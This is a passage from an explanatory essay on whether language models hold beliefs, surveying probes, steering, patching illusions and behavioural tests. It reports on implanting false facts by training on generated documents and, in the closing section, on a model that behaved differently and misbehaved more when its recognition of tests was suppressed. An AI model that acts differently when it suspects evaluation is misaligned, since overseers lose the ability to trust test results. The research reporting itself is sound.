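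The result for grammatical relations is weaker than it looks. Deleting 738 of 768 directions leaves only 30, and deleting random directions was nearly as harmful. In a second control, the researchers gave BERT the deleted property back as an extra input and retrained the final step. This restored accuracy to 93% for part of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so the deletion had also removed other information. When they hid the words that BERT had to predict, deleting grammatical relations had exactly the same effect as deleting random directions.

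### Making a model call false statements true

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used patching to find where a model might store a judgement of truth, then steered the model by changing the activations there. Their prompt gave two statements labelled true or false, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada" without a label. They patched in activations from a run where the prompt had "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". In the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2, three groups of activations affected the answer: those at the name of the city, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. The activations at the end of the statement seemed the most likely to hold a judgement of the whole statement.

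They trained probes on one topic, such as the locations of cities, and steered the model while it judged statements on another, the meanings of Spanish words. They scaled each direction so that, by the probe's own measure, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. Let D be the probability that the model answers "true" minus the probability that it answers "false", averaged over statements. The effect of steering false statements is

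(D_steered − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

Suppose D is 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, a gap of 1.4. If steering raises D for false statements to 0.5, a rise of 1.1, the effect is 1.1/1.4, or 0.79. An effect of 0 means that steering did nothing, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones.

| Training statements | Classifier weights, 13B | Difference of means, 13B | Classifier weights, 70B | Difference of means, 70B |
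|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Comparisons of numbers, larger and smaller | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The two kinds of truth probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the difference of means steered the smaller model far better. Its advantage was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, where the classifier weights from cities did slightly better at steering true statements towards false (0.99 against 0.89).

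The last row suggests that a direction can steer the model well without representing truth. Its probes were trained on text that was neither true nor false and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. They were poor at telling true statements from false ones, but their difference of means steered the model well. Marks and Tegmark point out that truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 for these Spanish statements. Pushing the model's activations towards "likely text" may therefore have much the same effect as pushing them towards "true". Negated statements would be a better test, since the correlation for "The Spanish word … does not mean …" was −0.89. Steering along a truth direction should still make the model accept false statements of this kind, whereas steering along a direction for probable text should make it reject them.

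Some researchers have tested whether steering changes more than a true-or-false label. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) examined whether models retract their own wrong answers, which they often fail to do even when they have the necessary knowledge. Truth probes tended to classify the answers that models stood by as correct and the ones they retracted as incorrect, even when this did not match the facts. Steering activations along the probes' direction changed whether models retracted their answers. This is better evidence about belief than labelling is, because the direction matched what the models did when they were wrong.

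Mendozza and Søgaard conclude from their steering results that models use the representations their probes found. Whether steering results support this conclusion depends partly on whether the steering vector changes the output more than a random vector of the same length does, and on whether it could have changed the output for a reason unrelated to truth.

### Moving an output that never depended on the label

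The earlier example of two units, A = y + 3n and B = n, shows how that can happen. The rest of the system receives only B, so it never uses the label y. The best linear decoder has weights (1, −3). Steering along those weights changes the activations from (A, B) to

(A + 1, B − 3)

The decoder's score rises by 1 × 1 + (−3) × (−3) = 10, so the label seems to have moved strongly towards +1. Steering also changes the output, because the rest of the system reads the noise and now receives B − 3. A researcher who saw both effects might wrongly conclude that the system uses the label.

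The difference of means, (2, 0), gives the right answer here. Adding it changes A but not B, and the output stays the same.

Ablation along the decoder's weights goes wrong in a stranger way. The decoder's score is y, and its weight vector has a squared length of 10, so removing that direction means subtracting (y/10)(1, −3) from the activations. This leaves

A′ = 0.9y + 3n
B′ = n + 0.3y

Before the ablation, B carried no information about the label. Now it does, so an operation meant to remove that information has put some of it into the only unit that the rest of the system reads. A new probe could still identify the label about 62% of the time, so Elazar and colleagues' procedure would run a second round, which would delete everything that remained. Their random control would reveal the problem, because deleting two random directions from two units also leaves nothing.

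The difference of means can also mislead. If most of the true statements in a training set are also familiar, the average activations for true and false statements will differ along any direction that represents familiarity. Steering along the difference would then affect a network that uses familiarity but not truth.

*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along each of six probe directions for metacognitive states, which concern a model's own processing, changed behaviour in the specific way predicted for that direction. It concludes that at least some of these states lie on the causal path to the output. The two-unit system shows that a change in the output is not enough to support that conclusion, but a different, predicted effect for each direction is much harder to produce by accidentally disturbing something else. The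 paper also considers whether the probes had learned shortcuts specific to their training tasks, and reports that they worked on kinds of questions they had not seen. That check would not have helped with the two-unit system, because its decoder is right on every input.

*Representation Without Control* (2026) recommends combining decoding with steering. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) also treats the effects of adding and removing a direction as two separate causal properties. This distinction is useful because adding a direction shows what a system can respond to, while removing one is a better test of what the system was relying on.

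### The dispute over misleading patches

Makelov and colleagues found that patching a single direction can mislead researchers, even though patching seems safer than steering because its values come from real runs. Their simplest example is a network with one input, x, and three hidden units with activations (x, 0, x). The output is 2h₂ + h₃, so it always equals x. The first hidden unit has no effect on the output, the second would affect it but is always zero, and the third passes x to the output.

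Suppose the input is 1, so that the activations are (1, 0, 1), and we patch in values from a run with input 5, where they are (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. But we could instead patch along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), a direction that combines the other two units:

(1, 0, 1) + (5/√2 − 1/√2)v = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

The output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had replaced the third unit's value, even though that value is still 1. The first unit differed between the two runs and the second can affect the output, so a direction that mixes them both differs between the runs and can affect the output. In an ordinary run, no information reaches the output this way.

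Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The model reads a sentence about Mary and John going shopping, which breaks off just before it names the person John gave some milk to. It should supply the name "Mary", and it does this partly by tracking which name came first. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 supply this information and that the small network in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues searched that small network for a direction that would make GPT-2 behave as if the names had swapped places, and found one that reduced its preference for the right name by 47% on average. Patching the whole small network, however, slightly increased the preference. When they removed the part of the direction that the next set of weights turns to zero, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the main vector that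 passes between layers reduced the preference by 141%, enough to reverse it, and kept nearly all of its effect in the same test.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion", arguing that the test would also flag the third unit in the simple network, which plainly carries the signal. Dropping the part of that unit's direction that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. If the shortened direction is rescaled to length 1, the output is 5, but it is also 5 for the misleading direction. The test therefore cannot identify the misleading direction in this network with or without rescaling, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader point that ignored directions are an ordinary feature of networks.

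Wu and colleagues also say that Makelov and colleagues found nothing in GPT-2's small network, because the patch changed the model's answer only 4% of the time, compared with 75% for the main vector. They object to measuring preferences instead of answers. If a patch lowers the probability a model gives the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference falls by about half but the answer stays the same. But GPT-2 normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 47% reduction on the researchers' logarithmic scale would leave it at about 6.5 to 1. That is a real effect, and Makelov and colleagues note that three components with effects of this size would change the answer.

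The two groups agree on most of the measurements but disagree about whether a pathway that is active only under patching is an illusion or a discovery about the network. Someone looking for beliefs wants to know what the network does when nobody intervenes, so Makelov and colleagues' caution seems right for that purpose. A large effect from patching one direction is suspicious when patching the whole component that contains it has almost no effect. The component might contain two signals that normally cancel, but Makelov and colleagues think it's implausible that this happens in as many places as their results suggest.

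Researchers often find such directions by automated search. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers propose an algorithm that the network might be following, match each of its variables to some part of the activations, and swap those parts between runs. They then measure how similar the network's outputs are to the ones the algorithm predicts. Testing every possible match would take too long, so one popular method uses gradient descent to search for suitable directions.

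A sufficiently flexible search for a match between an algorithm and a network would succeed for almost any algorithm. Suppose the match can be any reversible function f, however complicated, that translates activations into the proposed variable and everything else. The researcher swaps the variable, then uses the inverse of f to translate the result back into activations. Since activations preserve the input, f could compute the variable itself, even if the network never does. The inverse could then select activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts, provided that enough such activations exist. Flexible probes have the same weakness, and intervening on the network doesn't remove it.

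Restricting the search to straight directions and testing on new examples both help. Wu and colleagues criticise another experiment by Makelov and colleagues, on recalling facts, because each direction was learned from a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair. Such a direction may only make the model return the other fact's answer.

### Compensation and unnatural activations

An intervention with little effect can also mislead. Hu and colleagues cite work by Rushing and Nanda showing that when researchers ablate attention heads, later components partly make up for the loss, to a degree that varies with the input. A head may therefore look unimportant because later components compensated for its removal.

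Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that shows how to detect when one part of a brain can compensate for another. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in the motor cortex on both sides of its brain predicts which movement it will make. When researchers briefly silenced one side, the activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both, it did not recover before the wait ended. Each side can apparently restore the other, so an experimenter who silenced only one might have concluded that it was not needed. Researchers can likewise ablate a network's components together as well as one at a time.

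Networks can also undo steering. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes models that read sequences produced by a machine with hidden states. A "belief" here is a set of probabilities for which state the machine is in. Let η be the list of these probabilities, and let ηM be the resulting predictions for the next symbol. Some changes δ to the belief satisfy

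δM = 0

and so leave those predictions as they were. If two hidden states both produce an "a" next, for example, but one then produces a "b" and the other a "c", moving probability from one state to the other affects only predictions further ahead.

The researchers steered models along such changes and used probes to test whether the new belief persisted in later layers. It mostly did when they intervened in the second half of the network. When they intervened earlier, later layers largely restored the original belief, though this happened at fewer layers than when they steered by the same amount in random directions. So in most of the models, a belief has effects inside the network beyond the next prediction. But these effects are changes in what probes can decode from later layers, and they do not by themselves show that the belief guides what a model writes.

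Steering can also produce activations unlike any the model normally has. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati and colleagues gave a small Llama model long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model's predictions for the next number came to match the mean and spread of the list. As the mean varied, the activations moved along a curve. Steering in a straight line from the activations for one mean to those for another cut across that curve, and the predictions both shifted and became more spread out. Steering along the curve changed the mean of the predictions but kept their spread about the same.

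Moving activations in a straight line can change more than the intended property. Suppose activations lie on a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of a straight line between two points a quarter of the way round from each other is only about 0.71 from the centre. Moving along the line therefore changes the distance from the centre as well as the angle, which matters if later layers use that distance. Similarly, steering along a truth direction could make a model less certain or less fluent, as well as changing which statements it accepts.

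### From a causal effect to a representation

These results mean we need criteria besides an effect for deciding whether a state represents something. In 2023, Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for representations of linguistic properties, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. In Herrmann and Levinstein's summary, the activations must carry information about the property, the model must use the activations in the right way to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

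The label in the two-unit system and the misleading direction in Makelov and colleagues' simple network both meet the first condition but fail the second. The misleading direction differs between inputs but doesn't affect the output until someone patches it. Herrmann and Levinstein consider the third condition redundant for truth, since anything that marks statements as true or false can mark one wrongly. Researchers still have to distinguish a model's mistake from a probe's. If a probe returns "true" for a common misconception and the model then relies on that misconception, the mistake is probably the model's. If the model instead behaves as though the statement were false, the mistake is more likely the probe's.

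The phrase "in the right way" is harder to apply to belief than to grammar. A model should predict "are" after the word "People", but "is" if researchers change its representation of "People" from plural to singular. Beliefs allow no equally simple prediction, because their effects depend on what else the model represents and what it is trying to do. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive would both do better with more true beliefs, but would write very different things.

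They suggest tests in which the goal is clear. A prompt might say that it is raining, that you want to stay dry, and that you can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers would steer the model's activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then recommended the newspaper, which gives some protection, that would be evidence that it uses the representation as a belief. This would be more convincing than a change from "true" to "false" in a labelling task, because the prompt doesn't ask the model to label anything as true or false.

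Hu and colleagues' distinction between causal relevance and causal role applies here too. Marks and Tegmark's steering shows that the truth direction is relevant to the model's answer, but not what role it plays. The direction might represent a judgement that the statement is true, or it might only make the model more likely to output the word "TRUE". The second is less likely, because they trained their probes on statements without any question attached, but a further test could separate the two. Suppose the prompt asked for "YES" if a statement is false and "NO" if it is true. If the model uses the direction as a judgement, steering towards true should make it answer "NO". If the direction only favours the word "TRUE", there is no reason to expect that answer. The umbrella test would distinguish both from a third possibility, that the direction affects how the model labels statements but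 not what it infers from them.

### One direction and many beliefs

A truth direction would not be a belief even if it had the right causal role, because all the statements a model accepts share it. At best it would be a tag that marks a statement as accepted, and a belief would be that tag together with the state that carries the statement's content.

Propositional modularity requires more than a tag that works, because each belief has to be a discrete cause with its own content. Ramsey and colleagues built Network A to show how a system could do without such beliefs, but it too has a truth direction. Let x be its four hidden activations, and let w and b be the weights and bias of its output unit. Steering along w changes the total that the output unit receives to

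w·(x + cw) + b = w·x + b + c|w|²

With a large enough c, the network would classify every sentence as true, including "Fish have fleas". Unlike the two-unit system, it uses this direction to produce its answer. Steering along a direction that all true statements share can therefore succeed even if the network has no discrete beliefs.

Language models allow a stricter test, because a prompt can contain several statements and each has its own activations. In a simplified form, the vector at the end of statement i is

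aᵢ = cᵢ + tᵢg

where cᵢ carries the content, g is the truth direction, and tᵢ is positive if the model accepts the statement. Researchers can change t₁ without touching t₂. An accepted statement then has a location of its own and an interpretable content, and we can ask what it causes.

Inspector Clouseau's reasoning would be a good test case. The prompt could state that the hotel is closed and that the train is out of service, then report the butler's story and ask whether he is lying. Steering only the statement about the hotel towards false should change the model's answer about whether Clouseau could book a room, but not its verdict on the butler. Steering both statements towards false should remove the grounds for concluding that the butler is lying. As with the two sides of the mouse's brain, if changing one statement had no effect, that would not mean the model had not used it. Common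 sense assumes that there is a fact about which belief Clouseau relied on. Researchers could look for it by blocking the information that the answer receives from each statement in turn.

Some evidence suggests that models handle content and attitude separately. Steele and colleagues tested their idea of a shared format by telling models that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is red. They used questions about beliefs to identify part of the activations, took a colour from that part, and inserted it where the model answers about reality. The answer moved 87% to 95% of the way to the inserted colour, compared with 3% for their baseline. The mechanism that selects between Anna's belief and the facts did not transfer in this way. Fodor's theory predicts this kind of separation. However, the experiment moved only a colour, not a whole proposition, and it concerned what a prompt had just said.

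Most beliefs are long-standing and do not come from the prompt, so researchers have to change the weights to add or remove them. Makelov and colleagues cite studies in which small edits to the weights changed what a model said about one fact, even when the edits were made in places where the fact did not seem to be stored. The edits often failed to change what the model said about related facts. In those cases, the model resembles Dennett's Tom, who says he has a brother in Cleveland but believes almost nothing that would follow from it. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to such an edit, so an edit can also work by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use.

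Anthropic reports better results from further training on generated documents that treat a false claim as fact. After this training, one model asserted that cakes bake at 450°F (the standard temperature is 350°F), and it continued to do so when challenged and after nearly a thousand tokens of reasoning. Models that had only read the claim in a prompt abandoned it under pressure. Many of the implanted claims also affected answers to related questions, and truth probes scored them like ordinary facts. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were fragile, and the probes scored them differently.

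This shows that researchers can give a model a single new belief along with some of its consequences, which no one has done to a brain with an electrode. It doesn't show that the belief is a discrete part of the model, because Ramsey and colleagues' second network also stored one more sentence than their first, and no separate part of it held that sentence. To show that the belief about cakes is discrete, researchers would have to find what the training added and remove it without changing the model's other beliefs about baking.

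## Checking decoded states against behaviour in many situations

A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature when it writes a recipe or programs an oven, as well as when someone asks about it. People's beliefs also affect many kinds of behaviour, so researchers in both fields have begun to compare decoded states with behaviour that wasn't used to train the decoder.

### Distance from the boundary and speed of response

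Most decoding studies use only the sign of a linear decoder's score, to assign a label. Ritchie and Carlson (2016), in *Neural Decoding and “Inner” Psychophysics*, use the score's size to predict how long people take to respond.

Their reasoning comes from signal detection theory, a standard model of how people decide from uncertain evidence. Suppose people have to say whether a picture shows something animate. A decoder's scores for animate pictures follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. Scores for inanimate pictures have the same spread around −1, and the two kinds are equally common. If a picture has the score s, the logarithm of the odds that it is animate is

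½(s + 1)² − ½(s − 1)² = 2s

A score of 0.2 gives odds of about 1.5 to 1, and a score of 2 gives odds of about 55 to 1. People take longer to decide when the evidence is weak. If the brain bases its decision on the activity that the decoder reads, people should respond more slowly to pictures with scores near zero.

Carlson, Ritchie and others first tested this with existing scans of people looking at 92 pictures of faces, bodies, natural objects and artefacts. They trained a decoder to separate animate from inanimate things using activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a later visual area. Other people sorted the same pictures as fast as they could, and were quicker with pictures that lay further from the decoder's boundary.

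Ritchie, Tovar and Carlson (2015), in *Emerging Object Representations in the Visual System Predict Reaction Times for Categorization*, repeated the test with magnetoencephalography, which tracks the brain's magnetic field millisecond by millisecond. Each of their 24 pictures had a letter in the middle. In some blocks participants sorted the pictures as animate or inanimate, and in others they sorted the letters as vowels or consonants. A picture's distance from the decoder's boundary between animate and inanimate predicted how fast participants sorted the pictures but not the letters. Distances measured during the letter task also predicted reaction times for the pictures, so the decoder cannot just have detected preparation for a response or the effort of a hard judgement. The correlation appeared 60 milliseconds after the picture did, while the average response came at 469 milliseconds.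 Unexpectedly, the correlation disappeared between 160 and 180 milliseconds, in the middle of the period when decoding worked best.

These correlations are better evidence than the decoder's accuracy that the brain uses the decoded information. If a decoder separates two categories by a difference that the brain ignores, there is little reason to expect the pictures people find difficult to lie near its boundary. In the earlier system of two units, the decoder was always right and its score was always 1 or −1, so it could not have predicted which cases were harder. Ritchie and colleagues, who rejected the decoder's dictum, argue that information which predicts behaviour in this way is probably in a format the brain can use, but they do not think the existing results are enough to establish a representation.

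The relationship also differs between categories. In *Using neural distance to predict reaction time*, Ritchie and Op de Beeck (2019) chose animals and objects with matching shapes. In an area involved in recognising objects, distance had a correlation of −0.58 with reaction time (adjusted for errors) for animals, but only −0.12 for inanimate things. The correlation for animals was still −0.13 in early visual areas where a decoder could not tell animals from objects, so a small correlation is poor evidence that an area represents the category people are judging.

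In *Identifying and characterizing scene representations relevant for categorization behavior*, Singer, Karapetian and colleagues (2025) found such correlations both when people judged whether a scene was man-made and when they looked for a particular kind of place, such as a beach. The brain areas showing these correlations were largely different in the two tasks. They stress that the method does not show that the activity causes the response. Ritchie and Carlson acknowledge that a missing correlation is also inconclusive, because the brain may use the information in some other way.

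If this method were applied to belief, a classifier could predict reaction times without detecting belief, simply by detecting how soon people finished thinking. Douglas and colleagues' classifiers of belief may have detected this. An experimenter might avoid the problem by adapting the letter task. They could scan people while they check statements for spelling mistakes, then test whether distance from a boundary between accepted and rejected statements predicts how fast they judge the same statements later.

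### The case for behaviour in neuroscience

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, argue that neuroscientists too often treat behaviour as an afterthought. They think researchers should, in most cases, use behavioural experiments to work out what processes a task involves before looking for them in the brain. They borrow a comparison from the vision scientist David Marr, who wrote that nobody could understand how birds fly by studying only feathers. Better tools for intervening in the brain do not solve this problem, because knowing how to change a behaviour is different from understanding it.

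Mirror neurons fire both when a monkey acts to achieve a goal and when it watches another individual achieve the same goal. Many researchers inferred that the cells enable the monkey to understand the other's intention. Krakauer and colleagues object that no separate behavioural experiment showed that the monkey understood anything, so the researchers had no evidence of understanding to compare with the cells' activity.

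The experiments on area V5 avoided this weakness because Newsome and colleagues also measured how monkeys judged motion without any current. This let them show that the current acted like extra motion, which they could not have learned from a count of changed answers alone.

### Probe scores and graded preferences

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so it has nothing exactly like a reaction time unless it writes out its reasoning. Researchers can instead compare a probe's scores with how strongly the model favours one option over another.

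Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, gave two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, pairs of tasks and let them choose which to do. From the choices, they calculated a utility for each task, which is higher the more reliably the model picks that task. They then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the model's activations when it saw that task alone. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual utilities was about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When they left a topic out of training, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

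Unlike the decoders of animacy, this probe was trained on the same kind of graded behaviour that it later predicted. Tests that changed the situation provide more persuasive evidence. When the prompt included a remark such as "you adore cheese", the probe's scores predicted how the model's choices shifted. By default, the probe gave higher scores to harmless responses than to harmful ones, but the order reversed when Gemma was prompted to play an evil character. A probe trained on a separate model's encoding of the same text showed no such reversal, so the wording of the conversation does not easily explain it. Gemma chose a task about 99% of the time when steered towards it and away from the alternative, and about 1% of the time when the steering was reversed.

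The probe also separated true statements from false ones, although it was trained only on choices between tasks. A direction that appears to represent truth may therefore represent something broader, such as what the model evaluates favourably.

Researchers can also test for intentions by changing the situation, without looking inside the model. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, say that a model intended an outcome if it changes its response on learning that the outcome will happen anyway. Suppose a model tells someone with a heart attack to call an ambulance. If it suggests aspirin instead when told that an ambulance is already on the way, then by this test it intended the person to call one. In multiple-choice tests of helpful intentions, the largest models of the time scored nearly perfectly. Ward and colleagues define belief by consistent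 answers to questions, which is close to interpretationism, but they acknowledge that these answers may not generalise to other situations.

### Believing something or accepting it for a purpose

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) apply Krakauer and colleagues' argument to language models. They doubt that current probes can tell belief from acceptance, a distinction they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept something is to treat it as true for a purpose, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer may accept throughout a trial that her client is innocent while privately doubting it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one situation to another, whereas what people accept also depends on what is at stake.

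You may believe there is milk in the fridge and rely on this when you offer a guest coffee. If a baby will need the milk tonight and the shop is about to close, you will probably check the fridge. You still believe the milk is there, but you no longer take it for granted.

An accepted statement could pass many of the tests that researchers have proposed for belief, because it influences what a system does, can concern any subject, and has to be reasonably consistent with other things the system accepts. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes to distinguish acceptance from belief, and that probes trained on lists of true and false statements are too coarse for this. They want researchers to study models across many conversations that differ in their instructions, tools and earlier messages.

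Weakly electric fish sense objects in the dark through distortions in an electric field that they produce. Physiologists had been applying electrical signals to the whole fish. By observing the fish hunting, researchers learned that such signals mostly come from other fish, and that prey affect only a small part of the field. When they applied signals to a smaller area, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

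Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intention. A model that plans to end a line of verse with "hat" may also write the line so that "cat" would fit. Finding this fallback in the activations is not enough to conclude that the model has no intention to write "hat", because people often leave themselves a fallback when they carry out a plan.

Their criticism is fair for lists of isolated statements, but researchers can run probes and interventions while they vary the evidence and the stakes. They have good reason to, because behaviour alone can be ambiguous here. Suppose you think there is milk in the fridge with probability p. Checking has a cost of k, and being wrong has a cost of L. It makes sense to rely on the milk without checking if

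(1 − p)L < k

With p = 0.95 and k = 1, the left side is 0.5 for a loss of 10 and 5 for a loss of 100, so checking is worthwhile only for the larger loss. The belief is the same in both cases, but an observer who saw only the different actions might think it had changed. An internal measurement that stayed the same would help correct this mistake.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured each model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen answer. They then repeated the questions with an option not to answer, and later told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold. First-round confidence predicted when the models abstained, and the models also used their confidence to apply the thresholds.

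Most of this evidence comes from output probabilities rather than a probe. But steering Gemma's activations towards high confidence also made it abstain less. The researchers built the steering vector by comparing trials where the gap between confidence in an answer and confidence in abstaining was large with trials where it was small. The vector may therefore have acted partly on the choice to abstain, not only on confidence in the answer.

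### A test for one proposition

A test of belief could use the statement "The 18:10 train stops at Ashford". The model would act as a travel assistant that can look up live departures at a small cost. Researchers would vary the evidence (this year's timetable or a passenger's vague memory) and the stakes (a visit to a friend or the last chance to reach an exam). In some prompts, the user would ask the model to assume, for a puzzle, that the train stops there. The statement would have to come at the end of each prompt, because the model's activations on it can't reflect anything that comes later.

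Researchers would train a truth probe on other statements and then apply it to this one. The results should depend on what the probe detects:

| Change to the prompt | If the probe detects belief | If it detects acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Better evidence | Score rises | Score rises if the model now relies on the statement |
| Higher stakes, same evidence | Score stays the same | Score falls if the model stops relying on the statement |
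| A request to assume the statement for a puzzle | Score stays the same | Score rises |

They would also record whether the model looks up the departures. If the probe detects belief, the model should check more often when the stakes rise, even though the probe's score stays the same. Steering the model towards doubt should make it check when the stakes are low too, but the model should still assume the statement for the puzzle. Researchers might need a different direction for steering, since *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that the best direction for detecting truthfulness is not the best one for steering.

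A probe might respond to words such as "exam" or "assume", so the experiment would need many statements and wordings. Friedman and Duede say designing suitable data would be a research task in itself, and they are probably right. Some philosophers think people's beliefs are fragmented, so that different situations bring out different ones. On that view, a probe's score could change with the situation without ruling out belief.

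### Implanted facts under challenge

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested implanted facts, including the one about cakes, in many situations. They compared three ways of giving Llama 3.3 70B a false belief: a persuasive prompt, direct edits to its weights, and further training that included 40,000 generated documents. The 24 claims ranged from plausible news to an inverse cube law of gravity. To find out whether a model used the claim about cakes when not asked about it directly, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment.

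Prompted models and trained models both used most of the claims in such tasks, while models with edited weights did poorly. But only the trained models usually kept the claims when the researchers told them that they had just learned something false and should answer according to their real beliefs. They were also the only ones that usually kept a claim when a second model argued against it for four turns, and some of them argued back.

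A standard truth probe did not reveal this difference. For most claims, it classified the implanted version as true and the correct version as false in both prompted and trained models. Someone who relied on the probe alone would have concluded that the prompted models believed claims that they gave up under pressure.

The prompted models may have believed the claims they gave up when challenged, rather than only accepted them. Beliefs should respond to evidence, and a person who had heard something from one source might reasonably drop it after a good objection. To separate belief from acceptance, researchers would have to compare how models respond to good objections and to mere insistence. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training that makes models give more weight to facts in their prompts. This works better than ordinary prompting, but models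 still give up these facts more readily under repeated challenge than facts learned from documents.

Slocum and colleagues also trained a stricter probe on a smaller model in which they had implanted 20 false and 20 true facts. They looked for a direction in the model's activations that separated true from false, even for a fact left out of the probe's training. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events that could have happened but did not.

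Part of the probe's direction responded to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent some implanted claims more like suppositions than facts. Another part responded to how normal a text seemed. The generated documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, so the probe may have detected their style. Its success therefore does not show that the model disbelieved the claims.

Some models also gave different answers in different situations. One that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An experimenter who tried only one of these tasks would have been sure what the model believed, but would have reached the opposite conclusion from the other task.

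### When choices and stated reasons differ

A model's explanation of a choice is also behaviour, and it may not match what produced the choice. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options with four attributes each. For drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, each of which was low, medium or high. The researchers fitted a formula to each model's choices, in which the logarithm of the odds of choosing option A is

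β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Here each d is the number of levels by which A is better on one attribute, and each β is the weight of that attribute. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5, safety has a weight of 1, and nothing else matters. If A is one level better on efficacy and B is two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 1.5 and safety contributes −2. The formula then predicts that the model will choose B, mainly because of safety.

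On new problems, such formulas predicted 80.4% of choices. But the attribute a model named as most important matched the one with the most weight in the formula only 61.0% of the time. Some of the mismatches were close calls, as the model and the formula disagreed 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest, compared with 11% in the quarter where one attribute was furthest ahead. In 314 cases of disagreement, removing the formula's top attribute changed the choice 59.2% of the time, and removing the one the model had named changed it 36.0% of the time.

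Either of two beliefs could have led Inspector Clouseau to conclude that the butler was lying, so his case raises the same question. Freedman and Toni could investigate which reason mattered more by removing each one, and in these cases that was a better guide than asking the model. They did not examine activations, so a useful next step would be to test whether a probe identifies the attribute that changes the choice or the one given in the model's answer.

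### A deployed model that suspects a test

Behavioural tests are harder to interpret if a model acts differently when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic examined this in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report released with the model. In some test scenarios, the model wrote that it suspected a test. Researchers also found internal representations related to recognising tests. When they suppressed these representations, the model mentioned tests less often and, in some scenarios, misbehaved more.

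The suspicion seems to have affected what the model did as well as what it said, so good behaviour in a test may not show how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect one. The internal state also resembles a belief more closely than a truth direction does, because it seems to represent a particular claim, that the situation is a test. But it might instead represent that the text looks artificial. Researchers could tell which by giving the model real requests that look contrived and tests that look like ordinary work, each with clear evidence of what it really is.
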